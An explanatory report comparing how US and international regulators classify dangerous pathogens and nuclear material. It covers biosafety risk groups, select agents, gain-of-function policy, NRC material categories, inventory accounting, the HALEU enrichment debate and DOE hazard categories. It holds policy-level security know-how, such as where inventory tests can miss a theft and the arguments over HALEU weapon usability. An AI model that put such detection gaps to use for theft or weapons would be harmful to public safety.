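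For influenza viruses, whose genes come in separate segments, the draft bases containment on the risk group of the virus that supplied most of the segments, which staff can determine by counting. That rule could assign too little containment to a virus with a single dangerous segment, so NIH requires BSL-3 with enhancements for viruses containing any gene from the 1918 pandemic strain or certain other dangerous strains.

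When an organism is so new that NIH has to set the containment level, the institution's biosafety committee would describe the agent and the planned experiments and propose a level for each part of the work. A committee seeking lower containment for a weakened Risk Group 3 or 4 strain would also have to submit data showing that the strain is weakened. NIH would publish approved requests so that one laboratory's evidence could serve as a precedent for others.

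### The select agent list

The Select Agent Regulations take a blunter approach, listing the pathogens and toxins that officials most fear someone will misuse. CDC and the Department of Agriculture keep the list, which has about sixty entries. Laboratories must register before they hold a listed agent, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. In 2012 the regulators created a stricter class, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must also assess whether staff are trustworthy before giving them access, keep monitoring them, and add physical security.

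Tier 1 and the risk groups rank different dangers. NIH places the anthrax bacterium in RG2, presumably because the disease is treatable and rarely spreads from person to person. The bacterium is in Tier 1 because of its history as a weapon. A laboratory could therefore need modest containment but very strict security for the same organism.

The list mostly names whole species, but some strains of a dangerous species are nearly harmless. For decades, farmers have vaccinated livestock with the Sterne strain of the anthrax bacterium, which lacks part of what makes the disease deadly. Scientists can apply to exclude a weakened strain from the rules if they have evidence that it poses no severe threat, and regulators have excluded Sterne. If a scientist restores an excluded strain's virulence, the rules apply again.

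A list is useful for law enforcement because someone who faces prison for holding an unregistered pathogen ought to be able to check whether it is listed. But regulators can only list what they have thought of. SARS-CoV-2 was not on the list when it appeared, and regulators never made it a select agent. In November 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, they added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the 2003 SARS virus. Even a longer list could miss the most worrying organism, because it may be one that nobody has made yet.

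### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another, which had kept it from causing a pandemic.

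Supporters argued that health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics answered that an accident or a deliberate release could start the pandemic the research was meant to help prevent. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by a majority to support publishing Fouchier's.

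The select agent list already included highly pathogenic bird flu, and both teams worked in high-containment laboratories. Existing rules therefore covered who could hold the virus and what kind of laboratory they could keep it in. The dispute was over whether anyone should make a version that spreads between mammals and then publish the method.

The term "gain-of-function research" is unhelpfully broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and notes that such changes often occur naturally. Regulators needed a narrower test, so they began to ask what an experiment was likely to produce.

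The first attempts combined this question with a list. A US policy of March 2012 applied only to experiments that involved one of fifteen agents and toxins and might have one of seven worrying results. Guidance issued in 2017 dropped the list for experiments that might create a potential pandemic pathogen, but focused on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. NSABB (2023) warned that this emphasis could lead reviewers to overlook other research that made a pandemic more likely. A virus that kills one patient in two hundred would hardly count as highly virulent next to H5N1, yet it could kill millions if it infected most of the world.

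### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that tried to fix both faults. One category covered dual-use research, legitimate work that someone could misuse, and combined a longer list of agents with a set of worrying results. The other covered experiments with any pathogen, listed or not, if experts could reasonably anticipate that the work would create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. The policy also lowered the severity threshold, so a pathogen that causes moderate disease could qualify.

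Universities had prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH then withdrew its notice on implementing the 2024 policy, which left institutions unsure what to do with the procedures they had just written. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines for new restrictions had passed without any being issued.

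The replacement came in July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to biological agents in general and names seven results:

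- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more easily spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these results if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. If the research only has the potential for such a result, a new independent board must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. A result counts as potential if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". It does not count if they would call it technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy used nearly the same wording to define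 what experts could "reasonably anticipate".

In most of biosafety, a more dangerous experiment requires a laboratory with stricter containment. The 2026 policy bans some work regardless of the laboratory's containment. Scientists whose project goes to the board must submit a plan to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government states that this is not a plan for carrying out such research. The Asilomar conference also deferred some experiments, but Berg and colleagues tied the deferral to the containment "presently available".

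The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to this part of the policy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for making the work safe by investing in facilities and training. He thinks a ban could stop research needed to detect, prevent and treat disease. The government responds that for some experiments the benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks, wherever scientists do them. The two sides disagree about whether any containment is reliable enough when a single failure could start a pandemic, and about how much researchers can learn from such experiments.

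The policy still names particular organisms in places. A footnote specifies that the first result includes creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The rule on extinct agents is also partly about particular organisms, such as the 1918 influenza virus. The select agent regulations remain in force alongside the policy. The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new agents with software, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but it does not exempt proposals to build such designs in the laboratory.

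The government gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research the agency has already flagged stays paused until both are in place. Neither appears to have been announced by early December 2026, so the pause probably continues.

### Forecasting what an experiment will produce

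Reviewing experiments by their expected results works best when scientists are trying to produce those results. The H5N1 teams set out to learn whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and any competent reviewer could have seen that from the proposal. Other dangerous results have surprised the scientists themselves, so a reviewer would have had to predict what they did not. In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that their altered mousepox virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease, and even some that had been vaccinated.

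Reviewers also need a baseline for judging whether a change has enhanced an organism. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had combined the spike protein of the mild Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 with the rest of an early strain. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while the early strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. Critics and defenders of the study could accept these results and still disagree about whether it had enhanced a virus, because the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain but much deadlier than Omicron.

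The 2026 definitions add another difficulty because they depend on degrees of likelihood but give no figures. Two virologists might agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus spread more easily, but one might call that chance non-trivial and send the project to the board, while the other calls it substantial and concludes that the government cannot fund it.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, is less sure. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he says the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The article also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis,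 which spreads slowly and is treatable. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven results and a common subject of tuberculosis research, which may explain why so many of these projects were paused. A test based on results can evidently cover familiar organisms as well as new ones.

The scientist applying for funding must make the first forecast, in writing, of whether the project raises concern. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties give scientists a strong reason to watch their results closely, but also a reason to avoid experiments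 with hard-to-predict outcomes.

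## How nuclear material is sorted by type, quantity and enrichment

Nuclear regulators have less to predict than people who review virus experiments, because they know which materials can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear companies, can therefore sort material by weight and percentage enrichment.

Its rules cover special nuclear material, the US legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%.

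### Why the tiers follow usefulness for a weapon

NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* bases three categories on the material's potential for use in nuclear weapons, or "strategic significance". This ranks the danger of theft and leaves other dangers aside. Fuel fresh out of a reactor could kill someone standing next to it within minutes, yet it can rank below a can of plutonium oxide that a person could safely carry across a room. (Other rules classify facilities by the harm an accident could do.)

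Theft matters so much because the material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. To make it, a country has to build enrichment plants, or reactors and the chemical plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. A thief who takes the finished material skips all of that. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), five physicists and engineers writing in *Science*, add that the information and software that help people design weapons have spread around the world, making control of the material more important than it used to be.

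Category I, the strictest American category, starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These thresholds are well below the 8 kg and 25 kg that the IAEA uses, for its own inspections, as the approximate amounts with which someone might be able to make a bomb. The margin gives some protection against a thief who steals from two places or who needs less than the official estimate.

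### The three categories and the formula

The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* gives the limits. All the weights below are for the isotope itself, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 20 kg.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
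| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but below 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

The first two rows contain what NRC calls strategic special nuclear material. A company that holds more than one kind adds them up with a formula. It has a Category I amount, or "formula quantity", if

$$m_{235} + 2.5\,(m_{233} + m_{\text{Pu}}) \geq 5{,}000$$

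where each $m$ is a weight in grams and $m_{235}$ counts only uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. If the total is lower, the company applies a second formula, $m_{235} + 2\,(m_{233} + m_{\text{Pu}})$, and the stock is Category II if the result is above 1,000. Below that, it is Category III if the plain sum of the three weights is above 15.

The multiplier changes from 2.5 to 2 to 1 because it comes from the limits in the table, not from any physical property of plutonium. Category I starts at 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium, a ratio of 2.5, while Category II starts at 1 kg or 500 g, a ratio of 2.

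Suppose a laboratory holds 1,500 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,500 g of plutonium. Neither stock would reach Category I alone, but together they count as 1,500 + 2.5 × 1,500 = 5,250 g, so the laboratory needs the strictest protection. If it sends away 200 g of the plutonium, about two teaspoons of metal, the total becomes 1,500 + 2.5 × 1,300 = 4,750 g and the laboratory falls to Category II.

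Anyone with the weights and a calculator should get the same answer, which is more than biosafety committees can say of their risk assessments.

### Guards, barriers and vetting

The categories differ in what security is supposed to achieve. Kemp and colleagues describe the aim for Category I as preventing theft, and the aim for Category II as detecting it early. eCFR's *Subpart E*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, shows how far the rules diverge. Category I has several sections on physical security to itself, while Categories II and III mostly share one. The basic requirements for a fixed site are roughly these:

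| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | At least three between the outside and the material, with alarms between two perimeter fences | A controlled area with an intrusion alarm, and a vault-type room or secure cabinet for storage | A controlled area where staff can detect intruders |
| Guards | Armed guards and a tactical response team on site | At least one watchman on each shift | A watchman or an outside force that will respond |
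| Staff vetting | Federal background investigation | Screening by the company before unescorted access | None in the basic rule |
| Searches | People, packages and vehicles | Random searches of packages and vehicles leaving | None in the basic rule |

Guards at Category I sites must be able to defeat the attackers described in an official "design basis threat", which covers their numbers, weapons and possible help from an insider. The government keeps the details secret. Guards practise against mock attackers in "force-on-force" exercises. NRC's draft rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would cut the required number of security exercises from four a year to at most three, including at least one force-on-force exercise.

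The same draft would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in the performance objective for Category I, the strictest category. The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

A company that crosses from Category II to Category I has to upgrade its security from a watchman to a small armed force. This gives companies a strong reason to keep their stocks under the Category I limit, and many of the borderline cases below result from that incentive.

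### How accountants look for missing material

Guards watch for people taking material out. Material accounting checks whether any has already gone, perhaps a few grams at a time in an employee's pocket. Staff periodically stop and measure everything they have, then compare the result with what the records say should be there:

$$\text{ID} = (\text{beginning inventory} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{ending inventory}$$

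The inventory difference (ID) at a plant that dissolves, mixes and reshapes material is almost never zero, because scales and chemical assays have errors, some powder settles in pipes and filters, and waste drums are hard to measure. An ID of 400 g could mean that someone stole 400 g, or it could be due entirely to these ordinary causes.

Accountants therefore estimate how large a difference measurement error alone is likely to produce. They combine the uncertainties of all the measurements into one figure, the standard error of the inventory difference (SEID). NRC (2002) set the limit for Category II at three times the SEID, the same limit that already applied to Category I. A difference above that limit calls for investigation.

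Until then, the Category II test used a threshold of two standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors in about 5% of inventories and more than three in about 0.3%. Under the old rule, a plant that took inventory every two months would have had a false alarm roughly once every four years. NRC wanted to avoid disruptive and costly investigations that found nothing, and the new test makes false alarms very rare. However, a real loss now has to be 50% larger to trigger an investigation.

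A company with imprecise measurements would have a large SEID and might never fail the test, so NRC also caps the SEID. The cap is 0.10% of active inventory in Category I and 0.125% in Category II. Active inventory is roughly the material that staff had to measure during the period, excluding items that sat untouched.

Because the cap is a percentage, the test becomes less sensitive in absolute terms as a plant grows. A plutonium plant with an active inventory of 1,000 kg can have an SEID as high as 1 kg and therefore a limit as high as 3 kg, which is above the Category I threshold. Someone could steal a Category I quantity of plutonium without the inventory test detecting it.

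For this reason, Category I companies also have to monitor individual items and run frequent tests on separate parts of the process, where the quantities and errors are smaller. Category I plants take a full inventory every six months, compared with every nine months for Category II plants and once a year for Category III plants. Before 2003, some Category II plants had to take one every two months, more often than plants with more dangerous material. NRC corrected this in the same rule.

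All of this depends on accurate records. The rule in FindLaw's *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* requires Category II companies to have enough checks to catch falsification by any one employee, whatever their position, or by two people working together. It does not require checks that would catch three people working together.

### The international categories

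Other countries use almost the same table. It appears in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that opened for signature in March 1980, and in INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material. The current version of INFCIRC/225 is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011).

The treaty binds the countries that have joined it. The recommendations are not binding on their own, but *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series* notes that some supplier countries write them into bilateral agreements, so a country that buys nuclear material may have to follow them.

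The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces the treaty's minimum levels of protection for material in storage during international transport. Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entrances. Only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked may enter a Category I storage area, and its guards must be in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack.

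For shipments in Categories II and III, the sender, carrier and receiver must make arrangements in advance. Category I shipments also need escorts who watch the cargo constantly and stay in touch with response forces, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints the IAEA's table. Its limits for each individual material match the American ones, but it has no formula for adding materials together. Unlike the basic American definitions, the table includes a category for used reactor fuel. It also says that amounts too small for Category III should still be handled according to "prudent management practice".

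The table has changed very little in more than forty years. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) dates the first IAEA recommendations to 1972 and lists revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2010, with another now under way. In an early revision, the IAEA recorded that several member states wanted a review of the table "as soon as possible", but the 2010 revision still uses the limits from the 1980 treaty. Dozens of countries have written these limits into law, so changing them is slow even when people doubt them.

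### Splitting and pooling stocks

The American formula prevents a company from avoiding Category I by holding just under the limit of each material. A stock of 4.9 kg of uranium-235 and 1.9 kg of plutonium would fall just below both Category I limits if each material were counted separately, but the formula counts it as 9,650 g, nearly twice the limit.

Deciding which stocks to add together is harder. The NRC counts everything a company holds on one site or on adjoining sites under its control. Moving half the material to another city may therefore lower the category of both halves, but moving it to the building next door does not. For example, two laboratories in different cities with 3 kg of highly enriched uranium-235 each are both in Category II. If one ships its stock to the other, the receiving laboratory needs Category I protection for the combined 6 kg once the shipment arrives, although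 the total amount of material is the same.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because a thief who breaks into one of the two laboratories gets less than a formula quantity and would have to rob both to get one. But the rule relies on a second theft being unlikely. Kemp and colleagues recount that American regulators once reasoned the same way about research reactors and judged simultaneous thefts from several of them implausible.

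The US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories and sets its own security rules, also considers whether a thief could realistically collect a higher-category amount from several lower-category stores at the same site. It calls this "roll-up". If a thief could do this, the department protects those stores at the higher level.

### Diluted and highly radioactive material

A kilogram of plutonium counts the same under the NRC formula whether it is a solid lump of metal or spread through several tonnes of contaminated scrap. The scrap would be far less useful to a thief, who would have to move tonnes of it and then extract the plutonium.

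The Department of Energy deals with this through attractiveness levels, which rank material by how much work stands between it and a weapon. Order 474.2, which the department issued in 2011, has five:

| Level | Typical material | Where Category I starts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complete weapons and test devices | Any quantity |
| B | Weapon components and pure metal | 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 |
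| C | Oxides, fuel elements, concentrated solutions | 6 kg of plutonium or 20 kg of uranium-235 |
| D | Process residues, dilute solutions, moderately radioactive material | Never; Category II starts at 16 kg of plutonium or 50 kg of uranium-235 |
| E | Highly radioactive material, very dilute solutions, uranium enriched below 20% | Never; always in Category IV, the lowest |

Ten kilograms of plutonium in process residues would be Category I for an NRC licensee but only Category III at a Department of Energy site. The department's system saves a lot of money on guarding scrap, but it relies on some judgement that the NRC formula doesn't need. Someone had to decide how hard each kind of material would be for an adversary to purify, and an adversary with good chemists might find it easier than assumed.

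Radiation also helps protect used fuel from theft, because the fuel contains plutonium but is at first too radioactive to carry away without heavy shielding. Under the IAEA table, used fuel that started as natural or slightly enriched uranium is in Category II however much plutonium it contains. Fuel that was in Category I or II before use may drop one category while its dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre.

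At that dose rate, a person would have to stand a metre away for several hours to receive a dose likely to kill them, so the radiation may not deter a thief, especially one who doesn't expect to survive. The radiation also fades. A fuel element that qualifies for the lower category this year may no longer qualify in a few decades, so the operator has to keep checking.

### Uranium enriched just below 20%

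A company with 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% holds 5 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category I. A company with a tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% holds almost 200 kg of uranium-235 but is in Category II, and would stay there however much more of the same uranium it acquired.

For decades this hardly mattered, because few people used such fuel, and only in small amounts. Several companies now want to build reactors that run on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which Kemp and colleagues define as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. (The NRC starts the range at 5%.) Most designers prefer 19.75%, just below the 20% threshold. In 2024 the US government was funding more than ten designs, each with a core that would contain between several hundred and many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

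Kemp and colleagues argue that the 20% line is too high for such quantities. They trace the problem to 1954, when the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied uranium at various enrichments for the Atomic Energy Commission, NRC's predecessor. The commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was not usable in a weapon in any quantity. It considered large enough quantities enriched to between 10% and 20% to be of "weapon significance", and it limited the amounts it would export. But after another study in the 1960s, it exempted any quantity below 20% from its domestic security rules. NRC adopted 20% in 1979 as the lowest enrichment it would consider usable in a weapon, for reasons that remain classified.

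They suggest two possible reasons. A single research reactor held too little HALEU for a weapon, and the industry representatives who advised the commission expected a future of plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have made HALEU seem a minor worry by comparison. The threshold stayed the same even though that future never arrived.

Kemp and colleagues use a simple published formula for the energy of a nuclear explosion to estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. They estimate that an explosion at least comparable to the one at Hiroshima would take between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne of 19.75% HALEU. They recommend a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. Until then, they would either cap enrichment of power-reactor fuel at 10% to 12% or give larger stocks of HALEU above that level Category I protection.

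In a technical reply, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) object that the formula was meant for much more highly enriched material, in which the chain reaction grows far faster. The formula would also predict a large explosion from ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 6%, which they take as a sign that it cannot be used to distinguish a practical weapon from an impractical one.

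They also think Kemp and colleagues quoted the main expert witness selectively. J. Carson Mark, who led weapons design at Los Alamos until 1973, did tell Congress in 1984 that an explosion was possible down to 10% enrichment, but he said it was possible "on paper" and called the design penalties "quite tremendous". He also warned against treating enrichment as black and white, which complicates the case for keeping a line at 20% or drawing a new one at 12%.

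Both sides cite reactor-grade plutonium, a poor weapon material that the United States nevertheless tested successfully in a bomb. To Kemp and colleagues, the test suggests that technical obstacles like those HALEU presents can be overcome. Cosgrove and Read point out that governments knowingly tolerate this plutonium because eliminating the risk would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled nuclear power. They want HALEU's risks weighed against its benefits in the same way.

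The two sides' arguments about costs partly concern different policies. Kemp and colleagues say that starting Category I protection at 10% to 12% enrichment would let many designs go ahead with "only modest economic consequences", citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read find that support unconvincing, but they respond as though the claim were about a cap on enrichment. They argue that a cap would make fast reactors, which need a high concentration of fissile material, impossible unless they used plutonium, and they doubt that it would do much to prevent the spread of weapons. This objection counts against the cap that Kemp and colleagues recommend, but it has much less force against their alternative of guarding the fuel better.

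Cosgrove and Read concede that nobody without classified information can say how difficult a HALEU weapon would be to make, and they support the call for a study. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, sent *Science* an open letter objecting to the article.

Jill Hruby, administrator of the NNSA (2025), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, replied in January 2025. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by IPFM, a group of independent experts on fissile materials, reports that she was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies. She said the type of reactor and the form of the fuel were important, as well as enrichment and quantity, which suggests a test that uses more factors than the present table. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay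 Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes adding a Category I limit for HALEU.

The NRC's own rules already include a smoother measure. For some accounting purposes, the eCFR defines "effective kilograms" of enriched uranium as the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. By that measure, 25 kg at 20% counts as 1 effective kilogram and a tonne at 19.75% counts as 39. This shows that a regulator can write a rule in which a quarter of a percentage point of enrichment makes only a small difference, though the squared term is a convention and wouldn't settle how dangerous HALEU is.

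### How NRC protects HALEU now

NRC has kept HALEU in Category II but asks for more security than its written rules, which date from 1979, require. After the attacks of September 2001, NRC ordered extra security at Category I and Category III fuel facilities. The only Category II licensees at the time were research reactors and similar small facilities, and NRC dealt with them by letter. It never wrote new general rules for Category II, so that category's standard was the most out of date when companies began to apply for HALEU licences.

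Its staff now fill the gap one licence at a time. According to NRC's *Physical Security Requirements for Facilities With Category II Quantities*, they consider the attractiveness of the material and the quality of the applicant's security plan, then add measures as licence conditions. These could include background checks, patrols, and random searches of people and vehicles. Under the written rule, a company must detect unauthorised access early. The extra measures are meant to ensure that it promptly detects attempts to remove material.

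This works much like a biosafety committee adding precautions to BSL-2, and it has a similar drawback. An applicant can't look up in advance exactly what it will have to do, and outsiders can't check whether the NRC has treated two companies alike, because the details are secret.

NRC's draft rule of June 2026 would put the stricter approach into the regulations. Companies with Category II material would have to provide "prompt" rather than "early" detection, and to delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk. NRC could also add or remove measures for a particular site. Existing licensees could keep their current plans, which NRC considers good enough to meet the new objectives. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November, but NRC does not appear to have published it by early December.

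The draft resulted from a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the nuclear industry, and most of it loosens security requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacks that loosening but calls the stronger protection for HALEU "one bright spot". Edwin Lyman, who speaks for the organisation on nuclear security, also co-wrote the *Science* article. The draft only partly meets his request, because a tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% would still be in Category II.

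## How nuclear facilities and radioactive sources are sorted by possible harm

Categories I to III rank nuclear material by how useful it is for making a bomb, which has little to do with the harm a fire or other accident could cause. To classify facilities by the danger of an accident, regulators estimate how badly a release of radioactive material could hurt people and how far away those people would be.

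### Hazard categories at the Department of Energy

Contractors run most of the Department of Energy (DOE) sites, and they assign each nuclear facility a hazard category (HC) using a standard called DOE-STD-1027, which dates from 1992. In the current version, DOE (2018) defines the categories by who could come to significant harm:

| Category | Who could come to significant harm | What puts a facility there |
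|---|---|---|
| HC-1 | People outside the site | A reactor of 20 megawatts or more, or designation by a senior official |
| HC-2 | People elsewhere on the site | A smaller reactor, enough radioactive material to exceed the HC-2 threshold, or the possibility of an accidental chain reaction |
| HC-3 | People close to the release | Enough radioactive material to reach the HC-3 threshold |
| Below HC-3 | Nobody | Less than that |

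The thresholds come from the dose that an imaginary bystander would receive. For HC-2, the threshold is the amount of a substance that would give 1 rem to someone just under 300 metres away after an accident. For HC-3, it is the amount that would give 10 rem to someone 30 metres away. (The rem measures radiation by its likely effect on the body. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, including from medical scans.)

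For a substance that does most of its harm when people inhale it, the HC-2 threshold quantity (TQ) is roughly

$$\text{TQ} = \frac{1\ \text{rem}}{R \times (\chi/Q) \times B \times C}$$

where $R$ is the fraction of the material that gets into the air, $\chi/Q$ is a measure of how concentrated it still is when it reaches the bystander, $B$ is the bystander's breathing rate and $C$ is the dose from inhaling one curie, a unit of radioactivity. For powders, liquids and solids that do not evaporate easily, DOE sets $R$ at 0.001. A substance that delivers twice the dose per curie therefore gets half the threshold.

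The HC-3 thresholds are much lower than the HC-2 thresholds even though they allow ten times the dose, mainly because DOE assumes that the air at 30 metres is 720 times less diluted. DOE also calculates the HC-3 dose by five routes, including inhalation, food and direct exposure, and uses whichever gives the lowest threshold. For phosphorus-32, which biologists use to label DNA, that route is food, and the HC-3 threshold is 11.3 curies, compared with 4,770 curies for HC-2.

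HC-1 has no threshold quantity of radioactive material. A building that holds a lot of plutonium stays in HC-2 unless an official designates it HC-1, even if an accident there could harm people outside the site. Although HC-1 is defined by possible harm, in practice it mostly covers large reactors.

### Unmitigated consequence

The first classification is a quick check of the facility's inventory. Staff divide the largest amount of each radioactive substance the facility will hold by that substance's threshold for the category they are checking, then add up the ratios. A total of 1 or more puts the facility in that category. They also compare the amount of fissile material with published limits for avoiding a chain reaction, and the facility gets the higher of the two resulting categories. A facility that falls below HC-3 needs no further classification.

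Otherwise, staff may make a final classification based on the unmitigated consequence, which is the harm to expect if no safeguard worked. They consider how a fire, explosion, spill or earthquake could release the material with no filters, sprinklers or safe working procedures to limit the damage. They may take into account only the amount of material, its form and location, how easily it disperses, and what energy sources could act on it. This keeps a regulator from placing a dangerous facility in a low tier because its safeguards are good.

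Staff also cannot leave out a physically possible operating accident just because it seems extremely unlikely. DOE rejects a likelihood of one in a million per year as an automatic cut-off. Staff can exclude an accident if it would require a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody had any reason to make, or if physical laws rule it out. They cannot use the argument from physical laws if it depends on one of the facility's own safety features.

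### How an operator can argue for a lower category

A contractor can argue that one accident could not reach all the material. If two buildings stand apart, have separate ventilation and pipework, and cannot set each other on fire, staff may classify them separately, which DOE calls segmentation. Segmentation lowers the category only if the buildings would be independent in an accident, so the contractor has to consider events that could damage both, such as an earthquake.

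The contractor can also leave out material in certain sealed capsules and heavy-duty shipping containers. These must meet standards for surviving impacts and fire, and staff must keep records showing that each excluded capsule still meets them. This is an exception to the rule against crediting safeguards, since a capsule is a form of containment. DOE also recommends relying on the building's fire suppression system to protect some shipping containers from heat, so that system can affect the classification too.

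The most technical argument concerns how much material would get into the air. The standard HC-3 threshold for phosphorus-32 is based on a highly volatile or combustible form, half of which escapes. If the laboratory keeps it in a water solution, a release of 1% may be more realistic. That would raise the threshold fifty-fold, from about 12 curies to 600, unless direct exposure sets a lower limit. A laboratory with 100 curies could then move from HC-3 to below HC-3 without removing any material.

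DOE must approve any such move out of the three categories. If the laboratory changes the form of the material or puts something flammable next to it, staff must check whether the argument still holds. The same method can raise a category when more material could escape than the standard assumes.

A facility's category can depend on small technical choices. DOE's weapons arm, the NNSA, issued its own version of the method in 2011, with different assumptions about how the lungs absorb inhaled particles. Staff at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that advises DOE, concluded that the material in DOE's facilities did not justify those assumptions. They warned that a facility in too low a category would get a less thorough analysis, so analysts might miss controls it needed.

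The 2018 standard did not change existing classifications, and the regulation still requires contractors to categorise facilities "consistent with" the older version. According to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) warned that this wording would create "an inconsistent gradation" of facilities. Two buildings with the same contents could be in different categories because contractors used different editions of the standard to classify them.

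### What the category requires

Any facility in HC-1, HC-2 or HC-3 needs a safety basis, which consists of a documented safety analysis and the controls that make the facility safe enough to run. DOE's *Documented safety analysis* requires the analysis to describe the facility and its work and systematically identify natural and man-made hazards. The contractor then turns the results into technical safety requirements, which are binding limits on how staff operate the facility. Filters and sprinklers do count at this stage, because the purpose is to decide which ones are essential.

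A new facility may not start operating until DOE has reviewed and approved its safety basis in a written report. If the contractor later finds that the analysis may be inadequate, it must put the facility in a safe condition, notify DOE and evaluate the problem. The regulation (DOE, 2011) requires the contractor to submit that evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

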